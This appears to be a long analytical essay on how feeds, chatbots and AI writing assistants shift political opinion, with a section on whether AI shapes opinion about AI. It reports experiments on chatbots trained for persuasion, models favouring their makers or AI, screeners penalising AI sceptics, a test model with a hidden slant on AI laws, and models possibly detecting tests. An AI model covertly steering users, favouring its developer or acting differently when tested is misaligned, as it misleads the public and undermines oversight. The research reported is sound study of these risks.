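Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The ranking that added posts from credible news outlets reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations but lowered people's ratings of their experience by 0.068. A company that compared feeds by asking users how they felt about them would have rated this one lower. The ratings may be fair, since news can be unpleasant and the added posts came from accounts people had not chosen, but they don't measure the feed's effect on how citizens regard one another.

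### Changing whom people follow

Participants in the X experiment chose whom to follow, so it cannot show that new follows change opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. One group got progressive creators who mostly discussed politics, and another got progressive creators who mostly posted about subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally about policy. A comparison group got creators who almost never mentioned politics.

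Encouragement worked best when it came with money. Some participants could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos, and they watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator. By election time, those with either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those with non-political creators. In January, they were still directing more of their donations to liberal causes.

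The two progressive groups' policy views shifted by similar amounts, although only about 20% of the mostly non-political creators' videos touched on politics, compared with 77% of the political creators' videos. Each political video from a food or fashion creator therefore seems to have had more effect, and participants also rated these creators as more trustworthy. A feed that ranks only by entertainment could still change political opinions by introducing people to such creators.

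People who followed the non-political creators became more conservative than those who followed nobody new. Chmel and colleagues suspect that the quizzes led this fairly liberal group to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there. If so, simply using a platform more can shift opinion in whatever direction its content leans at the time. They also note that in slanted media environments, other studies have found that starting to use social media affects people's politics more than stopping does.

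The quizzes make it hard to tell how large these effects would be outside the experiment. Participants could earn up to $180 for paying attention to five assigned creators, so the experiment may overstate the effect of an ordinary new follow. But people probably trust creators they find themselves more than ones a researcher assigns, so it may also understate the effect.

### How far the results reach

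The main findings on X depend on about 600 people in each of two groups. The intervals for Republican priorities and the Trump investigations start at 0.7 and 0.8 points, so the true effects could be very small. The interval for Zelensky runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points. The combined index is stronger evidence that attitudes changed, but the size of the change remains uncertain.

The participants were volunteers from a survey panel, paid $2.50 to use the assigned feed and return for the second survey. They used X regularly, and the effect is probably smaller for people who rarely open it. The results come from one country and one summer, on a platform whose owner can change the algorithm at any time. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm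 was promoting whatever engaged people, which at that time happened to be more conservative. If so, it might favour the left elsewhere.

Belén Laspra, another expert on the same page, cites a Pew Research Center estimate that about 21% of American adults use X. If the algorithm moved all of them by 5.5 points on some question and affected nobody else, the result of a national poll would move by roughly 1.2 points. That is less than the usual sampling error in a poll of 1,000 people, but polling more people would reduce the sampling error without reducing this shift.

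The calculation leaves out effects on people who do not use X, including those who hear about its arguments from journalists and politicians, and the effects of changing a whole platform at once. In all these experiments, only a tiny share of a platform's users got a new feed, and politicians and activists kept writing posts that would do well under the old ranking. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would adapt.

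In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used a simulation to look for such collective effects. They fitted a model to five years of Italian political debate on Twitter (now X) and simulated giving everyone a chronological feed. In the simulation, users spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. Experiments that track individual attitudes, like the ones on Facebook and Instagram, could not have detected this change in the debate as a whole. The model covers only retweets, so it doesn't show whether opinions would also have changed. It also assumes that politicians and news outlets would post the same things under a different feed, although they might well write differently.

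Outside researchers can rarely test such changes on a real platform. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out that companies constantly run large experiments on their own users but seldom disclose them, and collaborate with only a few selected academics. The public is therefore judging the feeds of the same companies that could best measure how far those feeds move public opinion.

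## What chatbots and writing assistants do to political attitudes

Researchers can test a chatbot without its owner's cooperation. They pay for access to the model, instruct it to argue for a position, and compare people who talk to it with people who don't. These experiments can measure a chatbot's effect on opinion more precisely than the feed experiments could measure a feed's. They show much less about how often chatbots change opinions in everyday use, because the researchers arrange the conversations.

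### Nine minutes of argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after discussing it with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. The conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. They moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control group. Those who had disagreed with the chatbot at the start moved 15.2 points.

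In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more through conversation than through a 200-word written argument. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the later GPT-4o experiment was larger and better able to detect one.

The simplest way to make a chatbot more persuasive was to tell it to use a lot of facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving the model information about the user added only 0.43 points, which is evidence against the common worry that chatbots will persuade by tailoring their arguments to each person. It is also mildly good news for the council in the bus example, because an ordinary tester is likely to see an argument that works on everybody.

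Further training increased persuasion more, by up to 51%. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. The second model is a reward function for persuasion, whereas commercial developers normally use one for approval. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly the level of a much larger commercial one. It added less than one point, on average, to the commercial models.

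Developers can also change a model's persuasiveness without giving it a reward function like this one. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about its methods for outsiders to know why.

Persuasion and inaccuracy rose together in other comparisons too. When the March version was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The total number of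 claims, true or false, predicted persuasion.

That is partly reassuring, because people can check factual claims. But the most persuasive chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, which is more than most residents would look up. A chatbot can also mislead with true claims, for example by talking only about journey times.

After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers did not follow up the other models. Opinion drifted back much faster after one conversation than the 10% a month in the invented bus example, but repeated conversations could still keep it away from where it started. If a resident has one conversation a month, each adds nine points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next, she will eventually be six points from her original view just before each conversation and fifteen points from it just after. These numbers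 are probably too high, because later conversations are likely to add less than the first.

### Candidates, ballot measures and advertisements

Chatbots were less effective at changing opinions about famous politicians. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that in the American experiment, three rounds of messages shifted the candidate preferences of more than 2,300 participants by about two to three points on a 0 to 100 scale. About a third of the shift remained a month later.

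Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more likely people were to choose a candidate if the chatbot had argued for that candidate rather than the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
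| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure combines the effects of chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so the effect of a single chatbot is smaller. Canadians whose chatbot argued for Carney, for example, became about five points more likely to say they would vote for him.

In the same team's experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits on the 0 to 100 scale. A likely reason is that most Americans had heard years of argument about Trump but very little about psychedelics. If so, the bus network is more like the ballot measure, since most residents had no view on it a year ago.

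In Canada, telling the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence cut its effect on votes for Poilievre by 6.9 points but made no detectable difference for Carney. Vargiu and Nai add that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Such chatbots would bias a poll and misinform one side's voters more than the other's.

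Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Advertising estimates from real campaigns are hard to compare with survey experiments on chatbots, so this figure alone doesn't show that chatbots are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two within a survey. Some participants watched a 30 to 60 second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and others discussed the policy with a chatbot. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

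On a second issue, a $15 federal minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points. The corresponding video failed to play, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect at 5.9 points, using an earlier experiment and adjusting for differences between the participants.

These figures are not directly comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 points, which is an average shift on a 0 to 100 scale. Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so moving from neutral to mild agreement counts as much as moving to strong agreement. The chatbots also had more time than the video, typically writing more than 600 words over seven turns. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades more people than a short advertisement when people sit through them, but not which persuades more people per minute of attention.

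Chen and colleagues found that instructing chatbots to use facts did not generally make them more persuasive. In their second experiment, those instructions helped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. Without them, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by calling a representative, and conversations with more urging tended to produce larger shifts. The urging may not have caused those larger shifts, since a chatbot may urge action when the person already seems receptive. Still, the finding suggests that checking all of a chatbot's claims may not reveal all of its influence.

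### Signing a petition

If chatbots can change what people say in polls, the council might look at what residents do instead. Economists call the preferences people report *stated* and those their choices imply *revealed*. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots can change both.

The study's 14,779 British participants talked to a chatbot about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or about something unrelated to politics. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by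 19.7 in the second, which used different persuasion strategies. Participants also became more willing to donate to the organization.

The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across the eight strategies in the second it was 0.18. With so few points, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. (These figures compare kinds of conversation, so they don't show that an individual's opinions and actions are unrelated.)

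The results for particular strategies are better evidence that the effects on attitudes and on signing are separate. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, although they still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where chatbots changed the preferences of a candidate's opponents and made the candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote.

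So a poll and a petition can give the council different results. Suppose 700 of 1,000 residents approve of the new network and 100 would sign a petition for it. A chatbot that explains the timetable might persuade another 50 residents without adding any signatures, while one that reminds supporters to sign might double the signatures without changing anyone's opinion. These numbers exaggerate the contrast, since every strategy in the experiment produced some signatures. But the council can't avoid the chatbot's influence by measuring residents' actions instead of their stated opinions.

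### Slanted answers and suggested sentences

The chatbots in these experiments argued openly for a side. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a less obvious influence. They instructed one model to respond with a liberal bias, one with a conservative bias and one as a neutral American. About 300 Democrats and Republicans each used one of the three to learn about obscure political topics, and were told only that they would be using an AI model. Four in five began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine.

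The participants then imagined they were mayors dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and discussed their plans with the model. They shifted towards the model's politics even when it conflicted with their own. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

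Around two thirds of the people who used a biased model recognized that it was biased, and their answers shifted about as much as the answers of those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, and people who notice bias may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

A writing assistant can influence people's attitudes without answering any question. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays, some with an assistant that suggested how to continue. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up. In the first experiment, everybody wrote about standardized tests in education. Some participants saw phrases in favour of testing as they typed and could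 accept them by pressing the tab key. Others read a list of the same arguments before they started, and a control group wrote without help.

After using the assistant, people were almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group. That is roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so the suggestions seem to have worked about as well as nine minutes of open argument, though the topics and measures were different. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. The roughly 30% of users who never accepted a suggestion also moved toward the assistant's position. Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) covers an earlier experiment with essays about social media, which had results in the same direction.

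Few participants noticed. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". If the council asked residents whether its writing assistant was fair, it would probably get similar answers.

Nobody knows exactly why the suggestions worked. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the assistant's arguments fresh in mind when they answered. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, likewise say that researchers do not understand well what changes when people write with AI. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so the change in opinion may fade as fast as the effect of a conversation, or faster.

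### When a warning helps

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the shift.

A warning did reduce persuasion in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In the study, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued against their views on housing or other political topics. Some first read a few sentences explaining that chatbots can sound confident, may present information selectively, and can be instructed to persuade. Their opinions changed 48% less than the control group's (interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect, and the warning did not measurably reduce trust in AI generally.

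The true reduction may have been larger. The chatbot nearly always argued against a person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without being persuaded. Some of the change in both groups probably came from this tendency, which no warning could prevent.

One explanation for the different results is that people resist persuasion when they can see the attempt. A person can doubt a claim that a chatbot makes in conversation, but autocomplete presents the claim as the end of the person's own sentence. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments gave the same warning in both settings, and they also differed in their models, topics and wording. Knowing about the attempt is also far from complete protection, since participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature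 Asia, 2025) and their opinions still shifted.

### What happens to a draft

An assistant can also change what a text says without changing the writer's opinion. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked models from several companies to improve people's social media posts on contested topics. The models shifted the position of the posts even when told to keep the meaning. They also tended to shift it in the same direction, towards gun control, feminism and legal marijuana and against atheism and the death penalty. This kind of agreement between suppliers is important in Lindblom's theory.

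A company's instructions can change which side of a political issue its AI model favours. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers recreated the feature that explains posts on X. X's model, Grok, was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts in favour of abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary".

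Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated how small changes to posts could add up across a network. They adapted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people adjust to the opinions they see around them but keep some attachment to their own starting point. Here is a much simpler version with invented numbers. Everyone starts at opinion $s$, gives weight $\lambda$ to what others post and $1-\lambda$ to $s$, and uses an assistant that adds $d$ points to every post. Opinion settles where

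$$x^* = (1-\lambda)s + \lambda(x^* + d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x^* = s + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,d.$$

If residents start at 40 and the assistant adds two points to each post, opinion settles at 42 when they weigh others' posts and their own starting point equally. If they give others' posts 80% of the weight, it settles at 48, and their own posts read as 50. A nudge too small to notice in any one post could move a community by several points if people depend heavily on one another and little on anything else. The simulations used real network data from X and Facebook, but the change in opinion follows from the model's assumptions and was not observed in users.

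Writers often accept AI drafts that change how their opinions come across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then produced a version from each writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know the paragraphs' origin judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when AI had helped.

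Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme. But warning them that AI tends to make them seem so did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred, and telling the model to preserve their position did not reliably help. A method that generated several versions and chose the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own position cut the exaggeration by 55%. But writers liked the results less, and the share who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. The method also made them seem less confident and less clear, which they minded. Training an assistant on users' approval would therefore teach it to exaggerate their views.

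AI can also make writing more neutral. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays written with and without AI, and reports that heavy use moved essays away from taking a side. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position or reasons, which may explain why their texts exaggerated the writer's views instead. In either case, a council that reads residents' letters about the buses learns less about what they think than it would if they wrote the letters themselves.

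AI-altered drafts also affect readers. In a further experiment, Röttger and colleagues asked 7,996 people to rate their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points more than paragraphs that people had written alone. The difference was 2.9 points when AI had most changed how the writer came across, and there was no detectable difference when it had changed that impression little.

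### How much of this happens in ordinary life

Experiments may well overstate chatbots' political influence, because the researchers paid people to take part and told them what to discuss. Outside a survey, somebody who doesn't care about politics is unlikely to spend nine minutes arguing about it with a chatbot, and both teams led by Hackenburg call this a major limit on their results. Vargiu and Nai add that voters usually choose whether to use a chatbot and hear many opposing messages. A chatbot that discusses an issue without instructions to persuade may also have quite different effects.

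Figures on actual use support some of this caution. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, estimates that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, used chatbots for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election. If all these voters had talked to a chatbot that argued for the same side, and each had moved by 9.4 points, average opinion across the electorate would have shifted by 1.2 points, falling to about half a point after a month. With the smaller effect that Lin and colleagues found for American presidential candidates, the initial shift would have been about a third of a point. Use has probably grown since 2024, but a real chatbot would not argue for the same side with everyone.

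A third of a point can still matter in a close election. Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change an election's outcome. A difference that small matters much less to a council that wants to know whether approval of its buses is closer to 70 percent or 40 percent.

The objection about attention is weaker for writing assistants, because people who use them to finish an email or a post see the suggestions whether or not they wanted a political discussion. Competition also offers little protection if the main assistants lean the same way. But the researchers in the autocomplete experiments deliberately biased the assistant, and the shifts that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in ordinary models may be too small to change a writer's mind. No experiment has yet followed people who use an ordinary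 assistant for months and compared their opinions with those of people who write alone.

It is also unusually hard for a chatbot to change voters' minds in a national election, because they already have opinions and hear from both sides every day. The bus network is an easier subject. Residents ask the city's chatbot how they will get to work, and if nobody campaigns against the plan, the chatbot's answer may be the only account they hear.

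## When AI shapes opinion about AI and carries it to decision-makers

The council's poll also asked residents whether the chatbot serves them well. Residents are judging the chatbot partly on information it gives them. The same problem affects public opinion about AI in general whenever people use AI to learn about AI, write about it or tell a government what they think of it.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, tested a similar case. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, and the rest had an autocomplete assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for one side and did not tell the writers. They had to repeat the instruction to the assistant just before each writer's latest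 sentence, because otherwise the model tended to follow a writer who argued strongly for the other side.

Afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount. Convenience does not explain all of this, since people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Only 10% of people whose assistant agreed with them, and 30% of those whose assistant disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

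Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought before it, because stating an opinion beforehand might have committed people to it. The assistant had shifted even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. The council would have the same difficulty if it asked residents today what they thought of the chatbot a year ago.

The experiment was about social media, but AI ranks social media feeds, and some companies supply both feeds and assistants, as X's owner does with X and the chatbot Grok. A slanted assistant could therefore affect what people think of its maker's other products. But the researchers had built in the slant themselves, as in the later autocomplete experiments.

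### How models treat AI and their developers

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies for such a slant. The models discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies, and a judge model scored how favourable each answer was. A model's answers about its maker might be favourable because the stories about that company are weak, or because the model is lenient towards every company. Finke and Casper therefore compared each model's answers about its own company with its answers about other companies, and with the answers other companies' models gave about the same stories.

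On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means a model always defends its maker and always condemns the others. Models from xAI, which makes Grok, scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no detectable favouritism. Effects this small appear only in averages over many answers, so a resident could not detect them in a single conversation.

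Some of the answers concerned regulation. Asked whether OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, a DeepSeek model said it was not and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits of its own. Finke and Casper picked this answer as an extreme case.

At all four companies with measurable favouritism, the newest model showed the least. Developers may be correcting the problem, or newer models may be better at detecting when they are being tested. With only three models per company, the pattern could also be due to chance.

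In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) instead changed only the company's name in a question. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

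In another test, a user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a well-known paper on how employees can make their jobs more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The paper is real, so a fact-checker who looked at one answer might find nothing wrong. Claude Fable 5 did mention a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer, while most other models almost never mentioned one.

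The two studies disagree about OpenAI. Finke and Casper found slight favouritism there, which may appear when a model discusses a scandal but not when it gives a forecast or career advice. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models first, so their results are not a fair ranking of companies. Neither study measured whether users changed their minds.

Models may also favour AI as a field. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in or what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often AI should appear, so this might be good advice. Salary estimates are a firmer test because researchers can check them against real salaries. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the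 models' estimates by 10.2%, whereas the AI jobs in the data paid 2.7% more than closely matched ones. People who follow such advice and train for AI work gain a stake in the industry's growth, which may affect their later opinion of it.

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested models that screen job applications. Most of the models marked down candidates who expressed scepticism about AI, even though they did so constructively and stressed checking, accountability and human oversight. If employers use such screeners widely, applicants will have a reason to hide their doubts, and fewer sceptics will reach posts where they can decide how AI is used.

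There is little evidence on how current models discuss AI regulation. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bojic and colleagues in which models expressed more positive attitudes than people do towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) examines a test model documented to express scepticism when users bring up specific AI laws. The model shows that a developer could build in such a slant, but not that any developer has done so in a product.

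People also learn about AI by using it. Half of the topics that Hewitt and colleagues studied concern how chatbots should deal with people, so they had their control group talk to a chatbot too, about travel. A resident who uses the city's chatbot every week learns whether it gets the timetable right, but learns almost nothing about how the developer tests its models or whether the industry is moving too fast.

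### Agents that represent people

AI can change what decision-makers hear even if it doesn't change people's opinions. The drafts that exaggerated their writers' views are one example, but the writers could still correct the text. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested having an AI agent take part in a policy discussion on a person's behalf.

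They asked 746 Americans to divide budgets for AI safety among four priorities. On the topic of privacy, for example, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Each participant went through three processes in random order:

- **Direct discussion.** The participant debated the budget with four AI agents, each playing an invented citizen. No other human took part.
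- **Representation by an agent.** An AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued for them in a discussion among agents.
- **A single AI.** One model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself.

A Google model wrote the final budget in every process. Participants stated their preferred budget before and after each process, and these preferences changed every time. The change averaged 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent represented them. If Anthis and colleagues measured this the same way they compared budgets elsewhere in the study, a 15-point change means moving 15% of the money from some priorities to others.

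Some of that change is probably noise, because people rarely divide a budget exactly the same way twice, and the experiment had no group that divided it twice without a process in between. The 1.5-point difference between the two processes is better evidence of influence, since noise should affect both about equally. These averages also show only the size of the changes, not their direction. If half the participants moved money towards limits on surveillance and the other half moved the same amount away, the public's average budget would stay the same.

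Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Direct discussion also changed their own budgets more, which need not be a fault, because people join discussions partly to reconsider their views. But the other four speakers were all copies of one Google model, and participants' satisfaction can't show whether those copies fairly represented what other citizens want.

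Anthis and colleagues also ran discussions in which AI models played every participant. In the first 1,000 discussions, agents wrote policy statements about how to govern large groups of AI agents. The simulated people were so easy to satisfy that every discussion ended at the first opportunity, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

They then used 5,947 simulated budget discussions to test whose preferences prevailed. A simulated person got a final budget closer to their wishes if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred figures. Agents that spoke later in each round also had more influence. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence too, while those based on Mistral Large had the least. When the researchers repeated the experiment using only Google's models, the choice of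 model mattered less, but the other effects remained.

Suppose Maria and a neighbour from the city centre each send an agent to discuss the buses. Maria tells hers to be polite and brief. Her neighbour, who uses AI at work, asks for long messages and an exact number of buses per hour. The final plan may favour the neighbour even if most residents agree with Maria. A poll would at least have counted them equally. Fixed limits on message length and a random speaking order would remove some of this advantage, but the choice of model could still favour one of them.

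Agents may also stray from the positions they represent. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with different political positions drifted towards their model's leanings as they debated. In the DeepMind experiment, participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but 80% were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system to gain undue influence.

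The Habermas Machine, an earlier Google DeepMind system, drafts a joint statement from the opinions and criticisms that group members write. Tessler and colleagues, who presented it in 2024, found that participants often changed their positions afterwards and moved closer together. A poll taken afterwards would therefore find more agreement than one taken before, whether the participants had discovered views they already shared or had been swayed by the statement's wording.

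### Survey answers written by AI

Some researchers use language models to predict how people would answer a survey. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gudiño and colleagues in which these predictions matched individuals' policy choices better than predictions based on their political orientation. They also warn that the standard method, which gives a model a person's age, gender and similar details, produces biased and overly uniform answers. If the council asked a model to predict what residents think of its chatbot, the predictions would come from a system much like the one being evaluated.

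Poll respondents can have a chatbot write their answers, and someone could also sign up large numbers of invented respondents. How well a poll resists this depends partly on how it recruits people. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves out every poll that anyone can choose to join. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3% did. The gap shows how unreliable an open poll can be, though it doesn't show that AI wrote any of the answers. Random recruitment, mostly by post, makes it hard to add invented people, but it can't stop a real panel member from pasting the questions into a chatbot.

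### What polls about AI can show

Public opinion of AI in the United States leans negative, which suggests that AI companies can't shape it however they like. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said too quickly. Roser compares five other surveys that recruited participants randomly, and each found more Americans negative than positive about AI.

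Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

| Year | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became widely known, and has barely changed since. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who use AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Greater use has therefore not been enough to ease public concern. Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years but worsened again in 2026. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*,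 the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

These results are good evidence against the strongest version of the worry, in which AI systems determine what people think of them, but weaker evidence against a moderate influence. Opinion might have been even more negative without chatbots, or using them might have made people more favourable while news about job losses made them less so. A question about pace also leaves out what Lindblom called the grand issues, such as whether private companies should own these systems.

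How far to trust a poll depends partly on which way respondents were influenced. Suppose the council knows that its chatbot favours the company that supplies it. If seventy percent of residents say the chatbot serves them well, the chatbot may have contributed to that approval. If seventy percent want to get rid of it, the council can be more confident in the result, because residents reached that opinion despite the chatbot's slant.

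By the same reasoning, the 64% would be a minimum if AI systems and their makers pushed opinion only in AI's favour. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Some people who told the pollsters that AI is moving too fast may have got that view from a developer, so negative opinion is not necessarily independent of the industry, though it may still be right.

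*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Neither this result nor Americans' worry shows whether AI has captured public opinion. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. We would expect the opposite if using AI simply produced approval, but countries also differ in their jobs, politics and news.

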